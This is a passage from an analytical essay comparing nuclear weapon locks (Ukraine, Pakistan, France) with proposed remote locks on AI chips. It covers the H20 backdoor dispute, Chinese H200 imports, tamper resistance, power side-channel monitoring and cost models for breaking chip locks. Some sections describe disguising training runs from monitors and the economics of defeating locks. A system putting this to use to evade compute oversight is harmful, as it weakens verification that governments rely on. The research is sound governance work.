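Other governments could make it much riskier for Ukraine to take control of the weapons. The United States insisted that only one nuclear state should emerge from the Soviet Union. Ukraine badly needed loans from the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, and it would not have got them if it had taken control, according to the Belfer Center's *Budapest Memorandum at 25*, a 2020 report by Budjeryn and Matthew Bunn. Russia supplied the fuel for reactors that produced about 30% of Ukraine's energy. Russia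 might also have used force, and Budjeryn and Bunn think that if Ukraine had tried to seize control, it would "very possibly" not be an independent country today. Kravchuk complained in 1993 that Moscow and Washington were "twisting my arms painfully". Blair, however, thought the pressure was strengthening support for the weapons inside Ukraine.

Ukraine had promised to give up nuclear weapons before it was independent. In July 1990 its parliament declared that the country would not receive, make or acquire them. The promise was partly a reaction to the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, but it was also a way to get free of Moscow, whose command system ran directly to the nuclear units in Ukraine. Volodymyr Vassylenko, the diplomat who wrote the clause, later explained, "By being a nuclear power we could not have full independence."

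Russia's control of the codes was one of Ukraine's reasons for giving up the weapons. Weapons that only Russia could fire made Ukraine a target without protecting it, and they kept a Russian-run command system in the country. The lock may therefore have helped persuade Ukraine to give up the weapons, even though it could not have held for long.

Like Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had Soviet missiles for which Moscow held the codes. Both gave up their claims with less dispute than Ukraine did, according to *The Soviet Nuclear Weapon Legacy*, a 1995 study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Belarus favoured closer ties with Moscow, and Kazakhstan shared Russia's worries about China and wanted foreign investment. If the locks had decided the matter, the three countries should have behaved more alike. Budjeryn (2022) attributes the outcome in all three to their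 emerging ideas of national security, their domestic politics and American leadership.

It is less certain that Ukraine never considered taking control. Kravchuk and Yuriy Kostenko, the chief advocate of keeping the weapons for longer, both told Budjeryn that Ukraine had not seriously considered it, and the former chief of staff recalls no request for a plan. But all three were describing their own conduct about 25 years later. Polina Sinovets, who interviewed Kravchuk in 2016, writes that he was apparently interested in exploring a Ukrainian deterrent when he halted the removal of tactical weapons in early 1992.

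### Did Ukraine ever have usable weapons?

People who think Ukraine gave up nothing of military value point out that Moscow always controlled the launch system. Robin Möser, a historian of nuclear disarmament, writes in the 2025 forum that Ukraine never had operational control and never tried to get it. Pifer adds that it lacked the infrastructure to sustain a deterrent. On this view, Ukraine only stored an arsenal that Moscow controlled, and the popular story that it gave up the world's third-largest nuclear force is misleading.

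Budjeryn and Sinovets argue instead that Ukraine could have established direct control over part of the arsenal and built the missing industry, but lacked the political motivation. India, Pakistan and North Korea all succeeded with less to start from. Bogden goes further, citing a memo in which James Woolsey, shortly before he became head of the CIA, judged Ukraine's industry "capable of supporting a nuclear-armed state". The memo is good evidence about Ukraine's industry, but the passage does not cover how long the locks would have held.

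Much of this disagreement is about timing. Ukraine could not have fired a missile on any given day between 1991 and 1996, and few on the second side deny it. Budjeryn herself says in *When Ukraine Traded Nuclear Weapons for Security Assurances* (Arms Control Today, 2022) that Ukraine could technically have taken control "with some effort", but that the range of most of the missiles made them a poor deterrent against Russia. The remaining dispute is whether Russia and the United States would have let Ukraine finish the work, and whether Ukraine could have afforded to maintain the weapons afterwards.

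The second view seems more accurate about the locks. No published estimate suggests they would have kept out a determined Ukrainian government for more than about 18 months if nobody had intervened. But the first view is right that a country could break the locks and still have no lasting deterrent.

### Time for diplomacy

Moscow shipped tactical weapons out first rather than rely on locks it doubted. Budjeryn writes that all Soviet tactical weapons had PALs, but Sinovets cites General Maslin's statement that Russia did not finish fitting PALs until 1993. Brookings' *Russian Nuclear Policy and the Status of Detargeting* states that tactical weapons built before the early 1980s had none. Tactical weapons were also the smallest and most portable, and according to unconfirmed claims, any field commander could use them. When Ukraine halted the shipments in early 1992 with about half the weapons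 gone, Russian officials threatened to destroy the rest where they were. Moscow still finished the shipments almost two months ahead of the deadline.

Nobody could move 176 missiles from their silos so quickly, so the delay caused by their locks mattered more. In spring 1992 Ukraine and Russia were arguing over Crimea and the Black Sea Fleet, and ships loyal to Russia blockaded a naval base. If Kravchuk had been able to launch the missiles, each quarrel might have become a nuclear crisis. Because of the locks, he would first have had to order specialists to do months of work. Foreign intelligence services were watching for signs of such work, so Russia and the United States would probably have had some warning.

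According to Pifer, the negotiators needed that time to settle what security promises Ukraine would receive, how it would get the value of the uranium, who would pay to dismantle the missiles, and where the work would take place. Ukraine and Russia first tried to agree by themselves. They signed a deal in September 1993, but it collapsed within weeks in a dispute over whether it covered the SS-24s. In November the Ukrainian parliament accepted the START treaty on the condition that Ukraine would give up only 42% of the warheads unless it received guarantees and compensation.

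The United States then joined the talks directly, and the three presidents signed an agreement in January 1994. Russia would provide reactor fuel equivalent to the uranium in the warheads, the United States would pay for dismantling the missiles and bombers, and Ukraine would receive assurances about its security and borders. Russia broke those assurances when it seized Crimea in 2014 and again when it launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

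Blair had proposed another use of the time. Ukraine, Russia and the United States would each move warheads from missiles due for elimination into depots on their own territory, where inspectors from all three countries would watch them and give warning if anyone tried to take them back. Ukraine would keep its claim to the material and could stop Russia from firing weapons based on Ukrainian soil. This would give Ukraine more reason to cooperate than a lock that Russia alone controlled, but it would still leave warheads in a country that might change its mind.

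The delay was useful in Ukraine because Russia and the United States could detect an attempt to take control of the weapons, punish it, and offer an alternative. Ukraine also had its own reasons not to try. A government that wanted the weapons more, or had less to fear from its neighbours, might well have gained control of them before negotiations ended. A delay of the same few months could matter much more or much less for a chip, depending on how soon newer chips replace it.

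## Will a government accept a device that another state can lock?

Ukraine inherited its locked missiles, but a government whose companies import AI chips can choose whether to accept locked ones. If it refuses every chip that a foreign key holder could switch off, the strength of the lock hardly matters. The closest nuclear evidence on this choice comes from attempts to share PALs with other states, though much of it is second-hand.

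### Sharing the lock without sharing control

The US government debated at least twice whether to share PAL technology with Pakistan, first after Pakistan's nuclear tests in 1998 and again after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The New York Times revealed the debates in November 2007, and *No PALs For Paks* (Lewis 2007) quotes the main passages. Many of the government's nuclear experts favoured sharing because they thought few arsenals were more vulnerable to terrorists than Pakistan's. The State Department and others ruled that sharing would break American law and the NPT. The treaty bars nuclear states from helping other countries make or acquire nuclear weapons, and it does not count Pakistan as a nuclear state because Pakistan had not tested a weapon by 1967. Some officials also feared that PALs would teach Pakistan too much about American weapons.

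The Pakistanis had their own objection, a suspicion that any American technology in their warheads might contain a secret kill switch. Nobody found out how strong this suspicion was, because Washington decided on legal grounds not to share the technology. Under the sharing plan, Pakistan would presumably have set its own codes, yet it still worried that the United States would have a hidden way to disable the warheads.

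Pakistan did accept other help. The Bush administration spent almost $100 million over six years on a secret programme to help secure the arsenal, according to the newspaper's report, quoted in Columbia Journalism Review (2007). The money paid for things like helicopters, night-vision equipment and training, none of which could disable a warhead. Former president Pervez Musharraf said in 2009 that Pakistan had even given State Department experts some insight into its command system and security procedures. American officials believe that Pakistan has since developed its own coded locks.

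Pakistan has also bought American equipment on terms that gave Washington some control over it. The Congressional Research Service's *Pakistan’s Nuclear Weapons* (2016) describes a sale of F-16 fighter aircraft that the US government put to Congress in 2006. An American official, John Hillen, testified that the aircraft would not be able to carry nuclear weapons. He admitted that Pakistan could modify them, but said that American monitoring and "leverage" would prevent this. Pakistan had experienced such leverage in 1990, when Washington cut off its military and financial aid over the nuclear programme, but it still took 18 of the aircraft. It accepted foreign monitoring of its fighters even though it feared a foreign switch in its warheads. One likely reason is that it had few comparable aircraft to choose from. Another is that an F-16 keeps flying for a while after the supplier objects,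 whereas a locked device can stop at once.

The evidence that the French case involved PALs is weaker, although people often describe it that way. Richard Ullman, an American political scientist, revealed in *Foreign Policy* in 1989 that the United States had secretly helped France with its nuclear weapons. Some of this help was "negative guidance", in which French scientists described their work and the Americans indicated whether they were on the right track. The White House replied that the cooperation was confidential but legal. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Shared A-Secrets With France*, it cited a 1985 amendment that allowed the two governments to exchange classified information on the "safety, security and reliability" of nuclear activities. That wording could cover locks but does not mention them.

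Negative guidance deals with the fear of a hidden switch, whatever the French used it for. The recipient designs and builds the device itself, so a foreign laboratory has no opportunity to put anything in it. A dishonest adviser could still approve a weak design, but that is a much smaller risk than installing a sealed foreign component.

The Soviet case is the least well documented. Popular accounts say that Washington offered the Soviet Union PAL technology in 1971, but they give little evidence. The New York Times report mentions past American aid to Russia on "delicate points of nuclear security", which is too vague to confirm an offer of locks. The Soviet Union made its own locks in any case.

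China reportedly asked for help with locks in the early 1990s, and the Clinton administration refused for fear of revealing too much about American weapons. This is evidence of the supplier's caution, but not of whether China would have trusted an American device.

No state is known to have agreed to put a lock on its own nuclear weapons and let another state keep the code. Nuclear states have built their own locks or, like Britain with its submarines, gone without. NATO's host countries accept American locks, but only on American weapons, and Ukraine gave up the weapons it had inherited, whose codes Russia held. This fits the idea that governments refuse foreign locks on things that matter to them. However, nobody seems to have openly offered a nuclear state such an arrangement, so there is no recorded refusal either.

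### Would a published design solve the trust problem?

In *Open-source PAL*, a message sent to a cryptography mailing list eleven days after the New York Times report, the software engineer Dierks (2007) suggested getting around the suspicion by having volunteers design a PAL in public. He wrote that some nuclear states could use the education, and that a state offered American technology "may not really trust the source". Lewis mentions a similar idea from 1999, when a colleague argued after Pakistan's military coup that the United States should declassify basic information about PALs.

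Bellovin (2007), replying in *Open-source PAL*, did not think the project would be fruitful. He wrote that it is easy to make a circuit that keeps a bomb from arming, but hard to do so "with high assurance against attacks", which depends heavily on the design of the particular weapon. The lock has to be deep enough inside the weapon that someone who has it cannot simply bypass the lock.

Bellovin's answer does not rebut Dierks's point about trust. A state that built its own lock from public plans would not have to accept a finished device from anyone. But it would still have to work out how to fit the lock into its own warhead, and an outside expert could help only by learning about that warhead or by describing an American one. The United States did not want to reveal its designs, and Pakistan presumably felt the same about its own. Experts can therefore safely publish only the plans for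 the lock itself, which a nuclear state needs less than help with fitting it.

With chips, the buyer faces this difficulty. The chip maker knows the whole design and can build a lock into it from the start. The buyer receives a finished product with tens of billions of transistors, and a published plan for the lock does not prove that the delivered chip follows it. The proposals for jointly controlled locks therefore call for factory inspections as well as open designs.

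### The dispute over the H20

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, has already faced the suspicion that Pakistan reportedly had. It designed the H20 for China, with less computing power than its best chips, to comply with American export rules. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned the company. It told Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20 and to submit supporting documents. (A backdoor is a hidden way for an outsider to enter or control a device.)

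The regulator referred to American lawmakers who wanted tracking functions in exported chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill then before Congress, would have required them. The regulator also cited unnamed American AI experts who said that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It published no technical evidence that the H20 contained either technology. American proposals for controls on chips were apparently enough to cast doubt on a chip that no one has shown to have them.

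Nvidia denied the allegation immediately, and within a week its chief security officer, David Reber, published a longer reply: "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Reber argued that a kill switch would be a permanent flaw that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. He cited the Clipper chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s with built-in government access. He also rejected the comparison with phones that people can locate or wipe remotely, because the owner controls those features. This is a fair reply to CNAS and others who use the iPhone to argue for chip controls, since an operating licence would take the decision away from the owner.

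Nvidia's denial settled little, because a seller would deny having a backdoor whether or not there was one. Nvidia also had commercial reasons to reassure both governments, since Beijing could keep its chips out and Congress could force it to add the features it was denying. The accusation is not much better evidence. China was trying to build up its own chip industry, and a security scare about the leading foreign product helped with that, whatever the regulator believed. But if American law required a lock, Nvidia could no longer make this denial, and a Chinese buyer would know that the lock existed.

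### What China bought afterwards

Within weeks of the summons, Chinese officials were reportedly discouraging companies from buying the H20. The United States had previously barred a better chip, the H200, from China. President Trump said in late 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy it, and in January 2026 the United States began to consider export applications one by one. By May it had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

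Beijing then became the obstacle. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries as negligible even though more buyers had American licences. That month, Chinese officials reportedly told companies they could buy a limited number of the chips for training AI models, with perhaps fewer than 200,000 approved in total. Beijing wanted the companies to prioritise Chinese processors for inference, the work of running finished models.

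ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s in August, under import licences that Beijing granted case by case. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, each company could buy up to about 100,000 chips under its American licence but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. That meant keeping them in Hong Kong, which, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, does not have the electricity to run them.

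AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report, says that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong by November, at least three times the number Beijing was reportedly prepared to approve. Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000, and others bought through intermediaries. At the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card that needs no special permission from Washington, at a combined list price of over $35 billion.

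On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth there in the quarter ending 25 October. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

Fear of a kill switch probably explains little of this, at least directly. Reuters attributes Beijing's limits to a broader concern about dependence on American technology. American export controls had been giving China reasons to want its own chips since 2022, before there were any accusations about the H20.

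The division between training and inference is the most suggestive detail, but it has two explanations. Beijing may be letting in foreign chips for training because Chinese chips cannot yet match the H200 for that work. But a remote shutdown would also do the most immediate damage during inference, because it would interrupt services that customers are using, while stopping a training run would only delay a company's work. A government that feared a kill switch would therefore adopt much the same policy as one that only wanted to protect its chip industry.

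The companies' behaviour is easier to interpret. They ordered Nvidia products by the million and paid triple for the scarce ones, a year after their own regulator had warned about them. Either they did not believe the accusation or they thought the chips were worth the risk. But the chips had no acknowledged lock, so the orders do not show what the companies would pay for a chip that everyone knew an American company or agency could switch off.

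Nvidia's halt in November shows how much a lock would add to the supplier's power. When a company stops shipping ordinary chips, the customer cannot get more, but the 10,000 it already has keep working. If those chips had needed an operating licence from abroad, whoever issued it could have shut them down too by not renewing it. A buyer that accepts the risk of losing future deliveries may well refuse to risk losing the chips it already has.

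### The Pentagon as a wary customer

The American government has also clashed with a supplier that kept some influence over its product, though the dispute was over AI models, not chips. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to let the Pentagon use them for mass domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous warfare. In early March 2026 the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply-chain risk. It then cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems and told other contractors not to use Anthropic as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

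Anthropic asked the federal appeals court in Washington to overturn the designation. At the hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that the unpredictability of AI tools and the government's lack of trust in the vendor might justify it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). On 25 September the same two judges ruled for the government. They found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). A commentary on the ruling by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains that the majority accepted Anthropic's ability to influence its own models as a security risk.

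The same reasoning would easily apply to a chip lock. If the American government may treat an American company's influence as a danger, a foreign government can treat a key held by an American company or agency as at least as dangerous, and a Chinese regulator could quote the opinion in support.

The case is weaker evidence of what the Pentagon feared. The dispute began over contract terms, and the designation followed within days of Anthropic's refusal to change them. In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's supporting record "slim". If that court is right, the government was at least partly punishing a critic, and we can learn less from the case about how customers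 react to a supplier's power over them.

The appeals ruling may not last either. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) discussed it in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the ruling affects other suppliers. CCIA, a technology trade association that took part in the case as an outside party, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

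Even the Pentagon did not give up Claude at once, and required Anthropic to keep providing it for up to six months. Anthropic's lawyers called this a contradiction, but it is less of one if the Pentagon needed time to switch suppliers. The Pentagon could turn to several other American AI companies, unlike a country choosing between an Nvidia chip and a much slower one.

### When a buyer might accept the lock

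One argument against chip locks is that distrust will drive buyers to other suppliers, and the exporting country will lose both sales and influence. Another view is that buyers with no good substitute will complain but accept the terms. Both can be right, because some buyers have good substitutes and others don't.

A simple calculation shows what separates them. Let V be what the chip is worth to the buyer over its life, P its price, and A the net benefit of the best alternative. Let q be the chance that the key holder shuts the chip down, and L the buyer's loss if that happens. The buyer should accept the locked chip if

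V − P − q × L ≥ A,

or, put another way, if q is no higher than (V − P − A) / L.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chip is worth 100 to the buyer and costs 40, and that a shutdown at a bad moment would cause a loss of 200. If the best alternative has a net benefit of 30, the buyer can tolerate up to a 15% chance of such a shutdown. If domestic chips improve and the alternative's net benefit rises to 50, that limit falls to 5%. Cutting the locked chip's price from 40 to 30 then raises the limit to 10%. Customers who accept a lock today may therefore reject it as their own industry catches up, though a discount can restore some of that acceptance.

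A government will usually put L higher than a company does, because it has to consider more than one company's losses. Every locked chip in the country could stop on the same day, perhaps during a crisis with the state that holds the key. The government may also expect the key holder to extract concessions just by threatening a shutdown. It can therefore reasonably ban a chip that each of its companies would gladly buy. This is roughly what happened in China in 2026, although the worry there was dependence in general.

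Governments will also differ in how likely they think a shutdown is. A close ally might consider the risk negligible and accept an American lock in return for easier access to chips. China would not, and it also has the most advanced alternatives to American chips. So the buyers most likely to accept a lock may be those the exporting state has least reason to restrain.

Suppliers can also make the alternatives worse. Nvidia reportedly told foreign cloud companies that rent computing power to Chinese firms to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes a complaint that this will "definitely hurt business". Nvidia could make the demand because these companies need its chips. The same pressure might persuade them to accept a lock, but it would also give them good reason to look for another supplier.

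Sales figures could settle much of this if someone sold the same chip with and without a lock, in the same country and under the same import rules. The discount buyers demanded for the locked version would measure their distrust. Prices on the unofficial market would be a poor guide, since a locked chip is worth less to a smuggler simply because it might stop working.

The most useful test case would be a country that makes no advanced chips and is neither a close ally nor a rival of the United States. If its companies chose slower chips from elsewhere over faster locked ones at a similar price, distrust of the locks would matter more to them than speed. If they bought the locked chips and kept buying them as rival products improved, the fear of losing customers would look exaggerated. The test should count company orders separately from government import approvals, because the two differ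 widely in the Chinese figures.

Early sales could still be misleading, because buyers can easily ignore a lock that nobody has used. The first time a key holder shut down a customer's chips, every other customer would have to revise its estimate of q. Their next orders would be better evidence than their earlier ones of whether they accept the lock.

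## Can an AI chip resist the government that hosts it?

A government that has let locked chips into the country may later want to run them without the key holder's permission. It would have the chips on its territory, plenty of time to work on them, and perhaps its own laboratories. Hardware security researchers mostly doubt that a chip could resist such an attacker indefinitely. They are more hopeful that a lock could make evasion slow and expensive, which would deter many companies and smugglers, and that tampering by a government would leave traces. Very little of this is based on tests of real AI chips.

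### Who might attack the lock

"Tamper-proof" is not something a chip simply is or isn't, according to Ansari, who sorts possible attackers into three tiers.

The lowest tier consists of companies that want to avoid licence costs or reporting rules. They would mostly look for weaknesses in the firmware and software. Chip makers can in principle stop these companies with techniques that advanced chips already use in some form, such as refusing to run firmware without a valid signature. The middle tier consists of well-funded non-state groups. If their host country left them alone, they could physically attack some chips, though not on an industrial scale.

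The most capable attackers are states with specialised semiconductor laboratories. Ansari thinks they could realistically alter or reverse-engineer individual chips, but that doing this to thousands, one at a time, would be too expensive even for them. The greater danger is that a state might corrupt the supply chain, because a hidden flaw introduced during design or manufacture would be in every chip of a production run.

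Ansari concludes that imperfect protection can still be useful. Against the two lower tiers, it only has to make evasion cost more than compliance. Against states, the realistic aim is tamper evidence, which Ansari also recommends as the standard for treaties. The tiers are one researcher's reading of the published literature, and Ansari acknowledges that secret work by governments or chip makers may be further along.

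Attackers differ in how much they will spend and how much they mind being caught. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, which Aidan O'Gara and nine colleagues wrote after a workshop in 2024, uses three categories from CNAS. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very anxious to avoid discovery. In a covertly adversarial setting, they will spend a lot but want to stay hidden. In an openly adversarial setting, they will spend a lot and don't care whether they are discovered.

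While a government still wants deliveries of new chips, it has a reason to hide any tampering. If the key holder stops renewing its licences, the government has much less to lose and may attack the locks openly. An open attack is therefore most likely just after the key holder has used the lock.

Petrie intends the embedded off-switch mainly to stop a secret project outside any government, with $1 billion and a lot of hardware expertise. Petrie treats a state that has the chips and openly tries to unlock them as the "ambitious" case. The aim is to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, so the design could succeed even if a laboratory unlocked a few.

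### How layers of protection would work

O'Gara and colleagues define hardware as tamper-proof if no relevant attacker has the ability and budget to tamper with it, and as tamper-resistant if some relevant attackers can afford to tamper with it but others cannot. A chip that is tamper-proof in a country where smugglers are the only threat could therefore be only tamper-resistant in a country whose government wants to break the lock.

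They recommend several layers of defence, since an attacker might get through any one. One layer could be an enclosure with sensors, as in flexHEG, and another could be components that don't work with replacements. Some layers could also check and trigger one another, so an attacker could not study them separately.

Many sensors need power, so they don't work while the chip is switched off in a shipping crate. One remedy is to add a battery. Another is to derive the chip's key from tiny irregularities in its enclosure. Disturbing the enclosure would change the irregularities, and the chip could no longer reconstruct the key.

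Petrie's thousands of security blocks would slow an attacker down in a different way. The attacker would have to get past most of them without damaging the circuits around them, whereas in computer security one success is usually enough. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per block would be enough, because protective circuits in smartcards and payment terminals take up a lot of space. The blocks also have no shared enclosure. A single enclosure like flexHEG's is easier to strengthen, but all the security then depends on it.

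Changes in chip manufacturing help both sides. Smaller features and more layers make it harder to find and alter a security circuit, but also harder for an inspector to find a hidden flaw. The instruments an attacker would need are getting cheaper, and chip makers need similar ones to find manufacturing faults.

Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, reviewed the available supply-chain safeguards from design to fabrication. They found none sufficient by itself, and they too recommend layering them. A host government that imports its chips would have to corrupt a foreign design team or factory before the chips were made. That is probably harder than attacking a chip it already has, but the government would need to succeed only once.

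### What researchers have tried on real chips

No published test shows how long a lock on an AI chip would hold against a state. O'Gara and colleagues note that much of the research on tamper protection concerns low-power devices such as smartcards, and that nobody has tested the existing techniques extensively on high-performance AI chips. The Hardware AI Governance Lab at Oxford expected to release its first design profile in late 2026 and hoped to support proof-of-concept systems after that.

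The closest thing on the market to a chip that resists its host is Nvidia's confidential computing, which shields a customer's data and code from other people with access to the machine. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that Nvidia explicitly does not design the feature to withstand advanced physical attacks, and that researchers have already broken it at low cost. They also find that current commercial GPUs (graphics processing units, the usual kind of AI chip) have no tamper-evident way to record how they are used.

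Nvidia designed the feature for cloud computing, where the main worry is that one customer might spy on another. A RAND report that Ansari quotes says the existing features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". Ansari wrote in April 2026 that the feature did not yet work across several GPUs, but VentureBeat reports that Nvidia's new Vera Rubin system extends it to a rack of 72 GPUs. This makes it more useful for large training runs, but does not show that the rack could withstand physical attack by an owner with a laboratory.

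Academic designs often leave out the same attacks. *BARE-AI* (2026) proposes on-chip monitors to detect attempts to corrupt an AI model by disturbing the hardware. It excludes invasive physical attacks because they "defeat all non tamper resistant hardware equally", and it concedes that a flaw inserted during manufacture could bypass any monitor on the chip.

Protecting a chip is hard even when the owner wants the protection. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 experts from industry, government and elsewhere ranked the most important tasks in AI security. A tamper-proof module to prevent the theft of AI models came eighth, and it still needs to be developed. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs*, a 2025 conference talk on hardware that destroys itself, reported mixed results from trials on an older Nvidia data-centre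 GPU.

The best experimental evidence concerns monitoring chips rather than locking them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 and recorded its current in five-second samples. They made 930 recordings while the chip trained or ran 17 AI models, did other kinds of computing, or sat idle. A classifier using only the current could distinguish training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data.

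Gargiulo and Kulp then tried four ways of disguising training as inference, testing the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training hidden by three of the disguises. It caught only 48% to 88% of the training hidden by the remaining one, but adding a rule raised that to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, so even an operator who escaped detection would lose much of the benefit.

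These are good results, but they come from one chip and four disguises the researchers chose themselves. A state would have more time to find another disguise. The probe also has to be inside the data centre, probably with someone to watch it, and it cannot stop a training run.

Monfared and colleagues investigated a way to estimate how heavily a chip is in use without a visit or trusted hardware. An outside party sends the chip a computing puzzle and times the answer, which comes late if the chip is busy with something else. The researchers found that these delays reveal something about the chip's workload, but they describe the measurements as rough indicators that would not fully withstand a determined cheat.

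### A bomb in a vault and a chip in a rack

The physical differences between weapons and chips mostly make weapons easier to lock. The roughly 100 American bombs in Europe can stay in their guarded vaults for years without being needed, so a slow or inconvenient lock does little harm. If a device meant to ruin a stolen weapon went off by mistake, the government would have to repair one bomb but would still have plenty of others.

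A large data centre may have 100,000 AI chips or more, usually privately owned. The chips run and exchange data almost constantly. Each draws hundreds of watts, so an enclosure has to let the heat out without giving an attacker a way in. O'Gara and colleagues add that a sealed enclosure would keep the owner's technicians from repairing faults. They also warn that even a tiny false-alarm rate per chip could disrupt a cluster of thousands.

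Suppose each device had a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a false alarm that destroyed it. False alarms would destroy about one bomb a decade in a stockpile of 100, but about 100 chips a year in a stock of 100,000. At $30,000 a chip, replacing them would cost $3 million a year, and each alarm might also interrupt a training run.

Designers could make the alarm less sensitive, but that would also help attackers. They could also have the alarm erase a key that the manufacturer could restore, which would make mistakes less harmful. Either way, the lock would inconvenience the chips' owner for someone else's benefit.

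Guards make up for many weaknesses in a weapon lock, and some researchers would likewise protect the building instead of relying on the chip. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper, requires guards, access controls and inspections. With those in place, it argues, the parties could monitor existing chips using mostly off-the-shelf equipment, without having to examine the silicon in depth. The talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* proposes extending remote attestation to an entire data centre and adding tamper-evident cameras that outsiders could check.

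*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting recording devices on every cable between a data centre's chips and the outside world to take a digital fingerprint of all the traffic. An auditor could later pick a fingerprint, and the operator would have to send the matching data to a secure facility, which would check it against the work the operator had declared. Optical splitters would let the operator see everything sent to the auditor, so neither side would have to trust a processor made by the other.

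Cankaya and colleagues estimate that storing a year of outgoing data from a data centre with 100,000 chips would cost at most about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the data centre's own cost. The scheme assumes that someone is watching the building for hidden cables and transmitters. It makes it hard to get the results of secret computing out unnoticed, but does not directly prevent the computing itself.

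Protecting the building is closer to how the United States protects its bombs than putting a lock inside the chip is. But if the host government expelled the inspectors and disconnected the equipment, it would still have all the chips.

### When defeating the lock pays

A simple model shows how the number of chips affects the decision to attack. Suppose that someone has N locked chips, each worth v over a useful life of L months. Finding a way past the lock has a fixed cost of F and takes d months, during which the chips stand idle. Applying the method then costs c per chip. If the chips lose value at a steady rate, defeating the lock pays when

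N × v × (1 − d / L) > F + N × c.

The left side is the value that remains after the delay. As illustrative inputs, we use v = $30,000, F = $500 million, c = $2,000, d = 12 months and L = 48 months. F in particular is a guess, because nobody has built such a lock and tried to break it. With 100,000 chips, the possessor would gain $2.25 billion at a cost of $0.7 billion, but with 1,000 chips it would gain only $22.5 million at a cost of $502 million. The break-even point is about 24,400 chips.

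The next table changes only the delay.

| Delay | Value left in each chip | Chips needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| None | $30,000 | 17,900 |
| 12 months | $22,500 | 24,400 |
| 24 months | $15,000 | 38,500 |
| 36 months | $7,500 | 90,900 |
| 42 months | $3,750 | 286,000 |
| 45 months | $1,875 | Never pays |

The break-even point rises slowly at first. A second year of delay raises it by only about 14,000 chips, which would hardly trouble a large state. The lock becomes a serious financial obstacle to such a state only if it holds for most of the chip's life.

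A nuclear weapon is different because one can be enough. The same effort would pay off on a single chip only if that chip were worth about $667 million. No chip is worth that for its computing power, but a government or terrorist group that wanted a bomb might well value one at more than that. Designers of weapon locks therefore have to worry about every weapon, while designers of chip locks can tolerate losing a few chips. The main exception is a chip that holds something much more valuable than itself, such as a secret AI model or a key that unlocks other chips.

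The model also shows why a state is a more dangerous opponent than a company. Some Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s by November 2026. If those chips had contained locks, then on the illustrative figures each company acting alone would have had to spend $520 million to gain $225 million, so it would not have tried to break them. Ten such companies together would have had a net gain of $1.55 billion. A government could pay the fixed cost once and give the method to all of them.

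That depends on one method working cheaply on every chip of the same model. If each chip needed its own laboratory work, the cost per chip would matter far more than the fixed cost. Doubling F to $1 billion, the budget of Petrie's secret project, raises the break-even point only to about 48,800 chips. Raising c from $2,000 to $20,000 instead raises it to 200,000, and at $22,500 or more the attack never breaks even at any number of chips. The best defence against a state is therefore one that makes it start again with each chip, as Petrie's scattered blocks are meant to do. Corrupting the supply chain has the opposite effect, since it may cost a lot at the start but almost nothing per chip.

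A state that needs computing power for its armed forces and cannot buy more may value each chip at three times its price, which lowers the break-even point for an attack to about 7,600 chips. The threat of punishment raises the break-even point, to about 268,000 chips if the state expects to lose future deliveries worth $5 billion to it. As in Ukraine, the fear of what other governments would do could matter more than the lock. But if the key holder has already cut off both licences and deliveries, it can no longer threaten much of that punishment.

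### Why a short delay could still matter

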